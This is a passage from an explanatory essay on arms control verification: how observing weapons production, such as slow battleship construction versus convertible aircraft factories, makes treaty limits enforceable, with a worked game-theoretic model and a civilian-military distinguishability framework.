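# How Arms Limits on a Technology Are Enforced by Watching Its Production

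## What it means to limit a technology and enforce the limit

In arms control, rival states agree to restrain their own weapons in return for the same restraint from the other side. Some agreements restrain military budgets, troop numbers or conduct in war. Others set technology-specific limits, which cap or ban a named kind of weapon, component or input, such as battleships, long-range missiles or the uranium and plutonium in nuclear bombs. Governments that sign these agreements need to know whether their rivals are still making the limited items, some of which are much easier to see than others.

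In the 1920s a navy could not build a battleship unseen. The hull was enormous and usually stood in an open shipyard, and the ship took years to finish, so spies and newspapers had time to report it. It was harder to tell which aircraft factories were making bombers, because a plant that built commercial aeroplanes could switch quickly to military ones. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this difference to explain why the great powers limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the day) by treaty and without inspections, but signed no agreement limiting air forces.

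Unlike aircraft, battleships had observable production, meaning manufacture that outsiders can detect and roughly measure in time to react. Production is easier to observe when the work is large, slow, confined to a few places or distinctive in appearance.

### Where a limit can apply

States can apply a limit at almost any point in a weapon's life. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count agreements on research, development, production, fielding and use all as arms control. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) works early, by keeping the underlying technology from spreading. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid production and stockpiling but do not restrict the underlying technology. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed both countries to keep making missiles as long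 as they stayed under a ceiling. Other agreements restrict deployment, such as the promise to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, or use, such as the 1907 Hague rule against bombing undefended cities.

The stage of production that a limit covers determines what the other parties have to watch. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Fissile material comes from reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants, which are typically large, few and slow. Making the weapon is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at any of its military bases and pass off as testing of conventional explosives. Both bans are meant to prevent the same weapon, but inspectors would need far more access to check the ban on weapon-making.

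A limit on a weapon's use gives inspectors nothing to check until fighting starts. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed only military targets. Lamberth and Scharre recount that in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz, which ended the restraint. If a limit covers production instead, rivals can detect a violation in peacetime, when they can still argue about it or build something in response.

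### Compliance, verification and enforcement

A party to an agreement complies when it keeps the terms. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying. Monitoring is the part of verification that collects the information. Enforcement is what the other parties do to prevent, punish or offset a violation once they know of it. For example, a navy that starts building a battleship above the agreed size has stopped complying. A foreign admiralty that uses a spy's report to judge whether the ship breaks the limit is carrying out verification, and its decision to build a bigger ship in reply is enforcement.

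A state can stop a banned weapons programme without convincing others that it has. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States could not confirm this and invaded in 2003. It is just as possible for everyone to know of a violation and for nobody to act. UNIDIR argues in a separate paper on verification that detection is not enough without "clear and assured consequences" for the state in breach.

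A government has two ways to monitor a rival. National technical means are its own intelligence sources, such as satellites, aircraft and the interception of signals, which it can use without the other side's help. Negotiators have tended not to define the term because the same equipment has many uses besides checking treaties, though some treaties forbid the parties to interfere with it. Cooperative monitoring covers everything that needs the inspected state's consent, such as declarations, site visits, seals and sensors. The two can overlap. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe a rule in the START nuclear treaties that required each side, when asked, to open the roofs of its missile silos so that the other could count what was inside by satellite. Consent is hard to get because an inspector who comes to see one thing may learn about others.

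Timing matters too. Breakout time is the time a state needs, once it starts to cheat, to gain a militarily important advantage. The key test of a verification system, according to UNIDIR and VERTIC, is whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for action. Put as arithmetic:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a battleship takes three years to build, rival spies notice the keel after six months, and building a ship to match it, or responding in some other way, takes two years. The rivals have six months to spare. Now suppose a factory can switch from airliners to bombers in two months, and the response takes six. Even if a spy reports the switch on the first day, the bombers will be ready four months before the response is.

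The same test allows for small violations. In 1932 the British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but this did not worry it much because a large excess would be noticeable.

How much cheating counts as significant depends on where the parties set the limit. UNIDIR and VERTIC hold that a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a cap, because a single forbidden missile proves the violation without any counting. But Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban needs closer watching, because a state with no nuclear weapons gains a great deal from its first few, while a state with a hundred permitted weapons gains little from a few secret extras. The two observations are compatible, since evidence of a violation is simpler to interpret under a ban even though missing it has worse consequences.

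### What counts as success

Hardly any arms agreement has achieved perfect and permanent compliance. Lamberth and Scharre treat success as a spectrum. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they rank among the most effective agreements, has had violators, and two of the main nuclear treaties held for years before they collapsed. A more useful standard is whether the parties spent less, or faced less danger, than they would have without the agreement. The great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade under the interwar naval treaties, although they kept arming in other ways and the treaties prevented neither a later arms race nor a world war. O'Brien (2017), in *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936*, seems about right in calling these treaties "useful, if limited, exercises in arms restraint".

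Nobody can say exactly how much of the money saved on battleships was due to the Washington treaty, because we don't know what governments would have built without it. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues from the same Washington conference that arms control typically reflects a state's willingness to adjust its armaments and does not create it. If so, governments already wanted to save some of that money. That is a fair objection, but the treaty could still have contributed. A government that would like to stop building battleships will keep building them if it fears that its rival won't stop, and a limit that both can check removes that fear.

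### The main agreements

Much of the evidence on technology-specific limits comes from eleven agreements. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parties checked compliance with the nuclear and chemical ones.

- 1919, Treaty of Versailles: the victors of the First World War imposed arms limits on Germany and supervised them on German soil.
- 1922, Washington Naval Treaty: the leading naval powers capped the size, guns and total tonnage of their capital ships, without inspections.
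- 1930 and 1936, London Naval Treaties: naval powers revised and continued the limits on warships, again without inspections.
- 1968, NPT: states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- 1972, SALT I: the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to start no new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and relied on national technical means alone.
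- 1972, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty: the same two countries allowed themselves two missile-defence sites each, later one, and again relied on national technical means alone.
- 1972, Biological Weapons Convention: the parties banned biological weapons and set up no system of verification.
- 1987, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and admitted each other's inspectors.
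- 1991, START I: the two countries limited themselves to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each, with inspections, data exchanges and permanent monitoring at missile plants.
- 1993, Chemical Weapons Convention: the parties banned chemical weapons and accepted declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections of suspect sites.

Negotiators have often narrowed a limit to what they could check. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The treaty that took effect in 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but did not ban underground tests.

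### How common verification has been

Inspections like those under START are unusual. Two analyses of how states check on one another use *AMC Data*, a database of arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Both analyses began in a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so their findings are best treated as preliminary.

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight. At the top level, an independent body has the right to go and check. One level down, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Below that, parties can raise concerns with one another but have no binding procedure. The bottom level has no oversight and is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. The top level gained 17 new agreements in the 1990s,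 none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

These figures count only new agreements, so they leave out inspections that continued under old ones. START I stayed in force until 2009, and the US–Russian arms treaty of 2002, which had no verification provisions of its own, relied on START I's. The categories are also imprecise. Tefera and colleagues include the SALT talks in the great age of independent inspection, although the SALT agreements had no inspectors. More important, sorting treaties by their written oversight does not account for limited items that anyone can see. The Washington treaty had no inspectors either, and the great powers were content to rely on spies and the press.

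Tefera and colleagues attribute the decline to politics. They argue that verification requires mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability, and that this moment passed after the Cold War. Vulnerability is easy to accept as a requirement, but trust is more doubtful because states that trust each other have less need to check. Coe and Vaynman also argue that a deal needs no trust at all if monitoring is good enough.

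The other analysis asks whether states build stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has
- how deep the inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them
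- what the agreement provides on national technical means
- how many phases of the weapon's life the checks cover

The researchers gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, then to automatic triggers and coverage of phases.

| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 56.84 |
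| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over the parties' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 13.82 |

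Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. There are clear exceptions, such as biological weapons, which are among the most dangerous on the list but have some of the weakest checks. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to the symmetry between Washington and Moscow, which each had the incentive and the means to demand rigorous checks from the other.

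The score rates a treaty's design, and a well-designed treaty can still fail. The INF Treaty ranks third in the table but collapsed in 2019, after each side accused the other of violations. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and readers can change the ranking by adjusting the weights in an online tool, so the scores' two decimal places mean very little. A high score may also mean that the limited item was hard to see. The superpowers could use satellites to monitor the fixed silos they limited in 1972, but the INF missiles were smaller and on mobile launchers, so the parties needed inspectors.

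New START, second in the table, shows how far a treaty's practice can diverge from its design. It took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Each country could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming normally, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In 2023 Russia also halted the data exchanges. Both governments said they were still keeping to the limits, but for the treaty's last three years each had to rely largely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying.

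New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending more than fifty years of limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. The United States wants a new agreement that includes China, which refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller. When the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). They announced no new limits, verification or timetable for talks, according to the Slovak blogger Nanias (*Šen-čen*, 2026).

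## Testing whether a limit can hold before it is signed

Before signing a limit, a government can estimate whether its rival would still gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman do this with a mathematical model of two states, one that may arm in secret and one that watches it. They ask why rivals pay for an arms race when they could agree on its likely outcome and save the money.

### One state arms and the other watches

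The two states in the model dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and bargain over it repeatedly in short periods. In each period, the watching state either proposes a division or takes costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the other state accepts the proposal, it decides in secret whether to spend money on new weapons. If the spending succeeds, the watching state learns of the weapons at once, because the arming state wants to use them in bargaining. If it fails, the arming state has to spend again in the next period, and the watching state may discover the attempt in the meantime.

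Coe and Vaynman assume that the second state would arm if there were no deal, since otherwise there would be nothing to limit. The watching state would either tolerate the arming or respond to it, and both choices waste resources. Under a deal, the second state gives up arming in return for a larger share of whatever is in dispute. If the watching state catches it arming, the deal ends and both states return to the outcome they were trying to avoid.

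### How much detection is enough

A deal without inspections is possible if, and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols mean the following:

- δ (delta) is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. At 0.99, a gain next period is worth 99 per cent of the same gain today.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret spending produces the new weapons.
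- τ (tau) is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by keeping the deal.
- k is what one period of arming costs.
- W is what the arming state can expect once it has the new weapons.
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from the new weapons multiplied by the chance of getting them, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what a cheating state stands to lose. S is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance, because if it gave up more, it would be better off with no deal. The cheating state loses the reward if the weapons appear (probability λ), or if they do not appear but the watching state notices the attempt (probability τ(1 − λ)).

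Suppose that δ is 0.99, k is 0.1, S is 2 and W − V is 20. In the model, everything in dispute between the two states is worth 1 per period, so with this δ the whole future is worth 100. An arms race or war would therefore destroy 2 per cent of that total, and a state would gain 20 per cent of it by having the new weapons.

If secret arming has a 5 per cent chance of success per period, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 20, or 0.89. The expected loss is 0.99 × 2 × (0.05 + 0.95τ), which reaches 0.89 when τ is about 0.42. So the watching state needs a 42 per cent chance per period of catching an attempt. The same sum for other speeds of production gives:

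| Chance per period that secret arming succeeds | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 94% |

Slow production makes imperfect observation good enough, because the watching state gets many chances to detect cheating before the weapons are ready. If a state has a 5 per cent chance of completing its weapons in each period and a 42 per cent chance of being caught, and it keeps cheating until one of these happens, it has about a one-in-nine chance of succeeding first.

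A battleship that takes three years to build fits loosely into the model if each month is a period and λ is 1/36. The watching navy then needs about a 21 per cent chance of detection each month, which adds up to three chances in four within half a year. With the other values unchanged, no value of τ satisfies the inequality once λ exceeds roughly 10.5 per cent. A factory that needs only two months to switch from airliners to bombers has a λ of about one half, so even certain detection each month would come too late. Coe and Vaynman set such cases aside by assuming that periods are short enough for the watching state to react before much arming has taken place.

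The size of the prize, W − V, matters as much as the speed. With λ at 10 per cent, halving W − V from 20 to 10 cuts the detection needed from 94 to 39 per cent. Doubling the surplus to 4 instead cuts it to 42 per cent.

These percentages are illustrations, since nobody can measure S or W − V for a real pair of rivals. The table also holds both fixed while λ changes. The proofs in Coe and Vaynman's appendix show that, in the full model, S depends on what each state would get with no deal, which can change with the speed of arming. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a few would make little difference, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply.

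Most real limits bind both sides. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, so the surplus has to outweigh two temptations to cheat at once. If the states are identical, the chance of success is 5 per cent and the surplus is still 2, each state would need to detect the other's cheating 89 per cent of the time. If the surplus doubles because two states are saving money, the required detection rate falls back to 42 per cent.

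### What the inspectors also learn

When a state's own intelligence falls short of the required τ, the other side can improve that intelligence by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether their host was arming, some level of inspection short of perfect would always support a deal, however large the temptation to cheat. The watching state would lose nothing by trying a deal, because a violation would leave it no worse off than if there had been no deal.

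Inspectors may also see where a base is vulnerable or how few shells it holds, and their government can use this in a war or an arms race. Saddam Hussein, for instance, feared that inspections of his palaces would help the United States overthrow him. This transparency–security trade-off adds a second requirement, that the watching state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal.

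Coe and Vaynman's second inequality can be rearranged to show how much the inspected state can afford to give away. The most that the watching state may gain from conflict, over and above what it would get with no deal, is:

S − (δλ[W − V] − k)/δ

With the earlier numbers and a 5 per cent chance of success, this comes to about 1.1 on the scale where everything in dispute is worth 100. At 10 per cent, it is only 0.1. Fast production therefore makes a limit harder to hold, both because it calls for closer inspection and because it leaves less room for inspectors to pick up anything useful.

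Monitoring has to be close enough to deter cheating without putting the host at risk. No inspection scheme may be able to do both, even when both states would prefer a deal to an arms race. This is most likely with weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and with weapons whose factories are next to other military secrets.

### Ships, aircraft and conscripts between the wars

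The talks between the two world wars are a good test, because the same governments discussed ships, aircraft and armies in the same years. Capital ships met the first requirement without inspections, because rivals could watch their slow construction. In 1932 the British Admiralty called it "clearly unnecessary" to send inspectors to check the number of ships or the size of their guns. French and American officials also thought such ships were hard to hide.

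Armies were different because a state could expand them quickly. British officials observed in 1921 that any German man of military age was a potential soldier, and that the German staff would keep planning how to organise large numbers of them. They also worried that conscription would let the French air force call up skilled civilian mechanics in an emergency without having paid to train them in peacetime. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because aircraft factories were so easy to convert that nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. In the model's terms, λ was high and τ was low for both armies and air forces.

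Inspectors could have made the limits enforceable. Even the French, who tended to be strict, admitted that Allied supervision of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had worked, and they wanted the same kind of inspection in any agreement on land or air forces.

Britain refused inspection because its stocks of some war materials had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans also feared that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. No agreement on land or air forces followed.

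This is fairly strong evidence for the model, but it doesn't fit perfectly. In the model, an inspected state fears that the watching state will use its secrets against it. Britain also feared that France, a friend that relied on its protection, would lose confidence in it. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked, and inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth.

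Coe and Vaynman searched conference transcripts and internal British and American papers and found little support for a rival explanation, that governments limited the weapons they regarded as offensive and kept the defensive ones. Delegates argued about which weapons were offensive, but each country tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

Limits on smaller warships are harder for the model to explain. A British naval official wrote in 1921 that the Admiralty would soon hear of the construction of "a battleship or a submarine". If submarines were as easy to detect as battleships, visibility cannot explain why the Washington treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships but not of submarines. The treaty did not cap the number of cruisers either, although cruisers are not easy to conceal. Observable production seems to have made a limit possible but not certain.

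The broader claim, that this trade-off is a main reason arms control is rare, is less certain. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off was clearly present in some very expensive rivalries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and a negotiation that failed over inspections may have had other problems. "Rare" also needs some qualification, since Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

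### Gray's paradox

Many strategists think this focus on monitoring is misplaced. Colin Gray (1989), in *An Approach to Naval Arms Control*, a study for the US Naval War College, described what he called the arms control paradox. States that need arms control cannot get it, because the hostility that makes their weapons dangerous also keeps them from giving up anything important. Once they trust each other enough to disarm, they hardly need a treaty. In a 1992 book, Gray wrote more bluntly that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne, 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*).

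The paradox rests on Gray's claim that governments decide to fight, and that their weapons follow from what they want. He argued that a treaty restraining the weapons leaves the quarrel unchanged, and that a government moving towards war will abandon the treaty. His example was the interwar naval agreements. Payne reports that Harold Brown, the US defence secretary under President Carter, came to a similar view of the Cold War, thinking that relations between Washington and Moscow had shaped arms control much more than the reverse.

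Trachtenberg (2025) applies the argument to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He writes that American negotiators usually offer Russia and China stability, but both governments think the existing order keeps them in second place and are building up their militaries to change it. If he is right, better inspections would make no difference, because neither government would accept a limit that mattered.

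Gray, Payne, Trachtenberg and Costlow all wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it separately. Their argument is still serious because it accounts for why Germany and Japan abandoned the naval treaties even though battleships were no easier to hide in 1936 than in 1922. Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote that political changes in the two countries led them to do so.

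But the paradox is overstated, and Costlow's own account of the Washington conference contains a counterexample. While Japan was negotiating the treaty, it changed its official description of the United States from a "hypothetical" enemy to an "inevitable" one, yet it still signed. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, told colleagues that Japan was so much weaker than Britain and the United States that it would gain by holding them to a fixed ratio, even one that left Japan behind. Two states can expect to fight each other some day and still prefer to spend less on arms in the meantime.

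Gray might have replied that a treaty between such enemies could not have mattered much, but this makes the paradox very hard to test. If any successful agreement counts as proof that the parties did not need it, no agreement could be a counterexample. Someone testing it would have to measure how badly two states needed a limit before finding out whether they got one. Gray admitted that nobody can know which wars arms control has prevented, so his low estimate of its value is as uncertain as the high ones.

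There is also evidence that political relations and arms restraint reinforce each other, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* describes. This seems more plausible than a rule that relations must always improve first, although it is hard to say how much restraint improves relations.

### Why governments wanted the 1922 treaty

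The political view is more useful when it explains why the governments of 1922 were willing to sign. In *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, Maurer and Maurer (2023) point first to pressure at home. In the United States, Senator William Borah campaigned in Congress for a conference to cut naval spending, and President Harding had to respond. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, while newspapers attacked wasteful warship building. Japan's leaders also balked at the cost.

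Some of the cuts were under way before anyone negotiated. Costlow notes that in 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to plan assuming there would be no great war for ten years. Katō had designed a Japanese fleet of eight battleships and eight large cruisers, but he knew Japan could not pay for it and wanted a chance to scrap the plan.

The other condition was that Britain and Japan feared American shipbuilding. Harding told a friendly journalist before the conference that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would race them to build warships. British and Japanese leaders believed they would lose such a race. When the Americans rejected Japan's demand for 70 per cent of their tonnage, naval officials in Tokyo advised Katō to accept less, because the competition would be worse without a treaty. The three powers agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships.

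Both conditions weakened in the 1930s. Maurer and Maurer argue that the Depression turned Americans inward, and that Japanese naval leaders concluded that the United States had the factories to outbuild Japan but no longer the will. Japan left the treaty system and began to build. Maurer and Maurer conclude that the United States should strengthen its forces now to give Russia and China more reason to negotiate. One case is weak support for that conclusion. American building power did encourage a deal in 1922, but when the United States ordered a huge fleet at the end of the 1930s, Japan attacked before the ships were ready.

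### Military value and horror

Lamberth and Scharre offer a broader test that covers both politics and monitoring. They ask whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether those states could keep it (feasibility).

Lamberth and Scharre argue that the desirability of a limit depends on a weapon's military value compared with its perceived horribleness. They consider a weapon horrible if it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately, or threatens political or military stability. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the unique political value of nuclear weapons. States can easily give up a bullet that leaves glass fragments in the body, because it causes terrible wounds and has no special military use.

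Feasibility depends on four things:

- whether the rule is clear about what it forbids
- whether states can control their own forces well enough to comply
- whether they can verify that others are complying
- how many states have to take part

Clear, complete bans have generally survived better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A limit is also easier to arrange when only a few states can make the weapon.

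This scheme helps explain cases that are puzzling if we consider only monitoring. Anti-personnel mines are small and easy to make in secret, but the treaty that bans them has no formal inspections. One reason may be that a secret stock of mines would not change the balance of power much. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, W − V is small, so even weak detection can be enough. Horror at a weapon can also make a government want a ban, even when the ban would save little money.

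Capital ships fit the scheme less well. They were the most prized weapons of their time, and nobody thought them especially cruel, but they were among the first weapons the great powers limited after the First World War. Lamberth and Scharre count the risk of a costly arms race as a reason to want a limit. That covers capital ships, but it stretches "horribleness" to mean almost any reason for not wanting a weapon. Their scheme is better as a checklist than as a prediction, because a negotiator can't use it to judge how much feasibility will make up for a lack of desire for a limit.

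### Where the two explanations meet

The monitoring model works best for comparing different weapons under the same political conditions. The speed and visibility of production can explain why ships were easier to limit than aircraft in the same years, which relations between Britain, France and the United States cannot. The political view is stronger for comparing limits on the same weapon at different dates, such as battleships in 1922 and 1936.

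Much of what the political writers describe also fits into the model, because it changes S, the surplus from a deal. In 1921, a slump and the prospect of losing to American shipyards made a naval race look more wasteful, which raised S. S shrank when that prospect faded. In the worked example with a 5 per cent chance of success, cutting S from 2 to 1 raises the detection needed from 42 to 89 per cent, even if the shipyards and the spying on them stay the same.

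The model does not explain why S changes. It also assumes that both states know and agree on all the values. Japan's naval leaders of the 1930s, for example, misjudged how the United States would respond. A government that expects to win an arms race cheaply may see no surplus to protect, even with perfect monitoring.

Bargaining can also hinder an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's result depends only on whether a surplus exists, so they can ignore how the two sides divide it. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that real governments hold back because a state that seems eager for a deal invites its rival to demand more. An American president would not want to secure a nuclear agreement by making concessions that helped Russia in Ukraine, and a Russian official might want to save the agreement as a bargaining chip. Weisiger also thinks that leaders today do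 not see the lack of an agreement as harmful enough, since nothing since the Cuban missile crisis has frightened them as much.

Vaynman's book may explain some of the timing. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure what to expect. A government that is certain the other side would cheat won't negotiate, but if it comes to think the chances are nearer even, it may risk an agreement, though only with close monitoring. Governments that had been cooperating informally respond to the same doubt by putting their understanding in writing, with lighter checks. Her main example of a closely monitored agreement is the INF Treaty of 1987, which came when American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Her view is almost the reverse of Gray's, because the agreement comes before anyone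 can be confident that relations have improved.

The model is therefore more reliable for choosing between possible limits than for predicting whether a rival will sign. The dispute between the two governments is the same whichever item they limit, so a negotiator can compare items by how fast a state could make them in secret, how likely its rival is to notice, and how much the state would gain by cheating successfully. The negotiator has to judge separately whether the rival wants any limit at all, and to revisit that judgment after the treaty is signed. Japan's view of American power changed within about ten years, which is less time than a capital ship could serve.

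## Choosing an item that can be told apart from civilian goods

Most weapons share technology with civilian goods, which makes it harder to decide what to limit. A rocket can carry a warhead or a weather satellite, and a nuclear plant can make material for power stations or bombs. Limiting the civilian version as well harms the economy, but exempting it lets a rival pass off weapons work as civilian. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that every modern arms agreement has covered something with at least some civilian use, so civilian use alone does not rule out an agreement. They argue that it matters more how easily outsiders can tell the military form from the civilian one (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration).

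### Two tests

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four features:

- **Physical features.** A battleship's heavy guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, whereas some of the germs that can serve as weapons also have peaceful uses, and all are microscopic.
- **Development path.** Shipyards built warships individually but turned out merchant ships in large numbers by simpler methods. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.
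- **Deployment.** Armed forces may keep a weapon in places, or use it in ways, that make no sense for a civilian owner.
- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time a rival has to notice.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a technology that is hard to distinguish from civilian goods has a low τ, because a spy may see the work and still not know whether it breaks the limit. Fast conversion to military use raises λ, the chance that secret arming succeeds before anyone reacts.

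Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how much each unit costs, since cheaper technologies spread more widely. It matters because inspectors of a highly integrated technology learn more than whether a state is complying. If two states ban armed drones and one inspects the other's civilian drone factories, its inspectors can confirm that the factories make no armed drones. But they also learn how many military drones of other kinds the country could build in a war, which buildings to bomb, and perhaps how its best commercial drones work. By contrast, an inspector at a uranium plant learns a lot about the country's nuclear capacity but almost nothing about its tanks or warships.

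Vaynman and Volpe score a technology's military and civilian use separately, because it can be common in one and rare in the other. Armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little besides setting off avalanches. Chemical weapons are a specialised military item, but related technology is used throughout civilian industry.

### What the combinations predict

The two tests give four combinations, and each should favour a different kind of agreement. To check this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons since the industrial revolution. They split some of these into separate periods because the technology had changed, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode they wrote a case study, scored the technology high or low on each test, and looked at what governments negotiated and what worried them.

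| Technology | Predicted agreement | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Few obstacles, with a choice of ways to monitor | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles after 1970 and on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Narrow limits with intrusive inspections | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early long-range rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
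| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Monitoring from outside, or tightly restricted inspections | 16 | Some limits on many of them, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | No workable agreement | 5 | None on cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles or later space systems; a biological weapons ban without verification |

The predictions account better for the form of the agreements than for whether agreements exist. States accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear material, which is hard to distinguish from civilian goods but has few uses. The naval powers relied on their own intelligence to monitor warships, which are easy to distinguish but are related to many other kinds of ship. When states let inspectors check widely used weapons, they restricted the inspections. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, inspectors could count incoming weapons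 only at named ports of entry. Egypt and Israel confined inspections to certain zones, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited where inspectors could go and for how long.

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall into it.

The study has some weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves, and their codebook asks the scorer to weigh the four features case by case, without a formula. There are only two grades, so a borderline case must be given one or the other. For example, they score aircraft as easy to distinguish, despite the interwar worries about convertible aircraft factories. A single grade cannot show that a finished bomber may be easy to recognise even when the factory that will build it is not.

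The predictions are also hard to disprove. A missile freeze that collapsed in the 1960s counts as strong support for the second row of the table, where agreement is supposed to be possible, because the talks broke down over detection. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as support for the dead zone, even though it is an agreement, because nobody can verify it. The evidence also depends on which period a case is assigned to. The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned space-based missile defences, but Vaynman and Volpe discuss it under the period that ends in 1970, when space technology was still easy to distinguish.

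The study's most important gap for a negotiator is that Vaynman and Volpe exclude components, such as engines and semiconductors, and means of production, such as machine tools and high-performance computers. They explain in their appendix that most of these would score as hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no state has seriously tried to limit them. Including them would have inflated the support for the theory, since states had little reason to want such limits. Excluding them is a sensible way to avoid bias, but it means we can learn little from the study about limits on parts and factories. The main exception is nuclear technology, which they score by the capacity to make fissile material, so one of their clearest successes depends on watching an input to the weapon.

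### The missile freeze of 1964 and SALT I

In January 1964, at disarmament talks in Geneva, the United States proposed that the superpowers freeze their long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing numbers. The plan allowed unlimited production of boosters, the rockets that lift satellites and spacecraft, but included checks to keep them from becoming a loophole. Each side would declare its missile and booster factories, announce its production plans, give notice of every launch and let inspectors see the rocket beforehand. Each side would also explain what each booster was for, so that neither could stockpile boosters and convert them into missiles.

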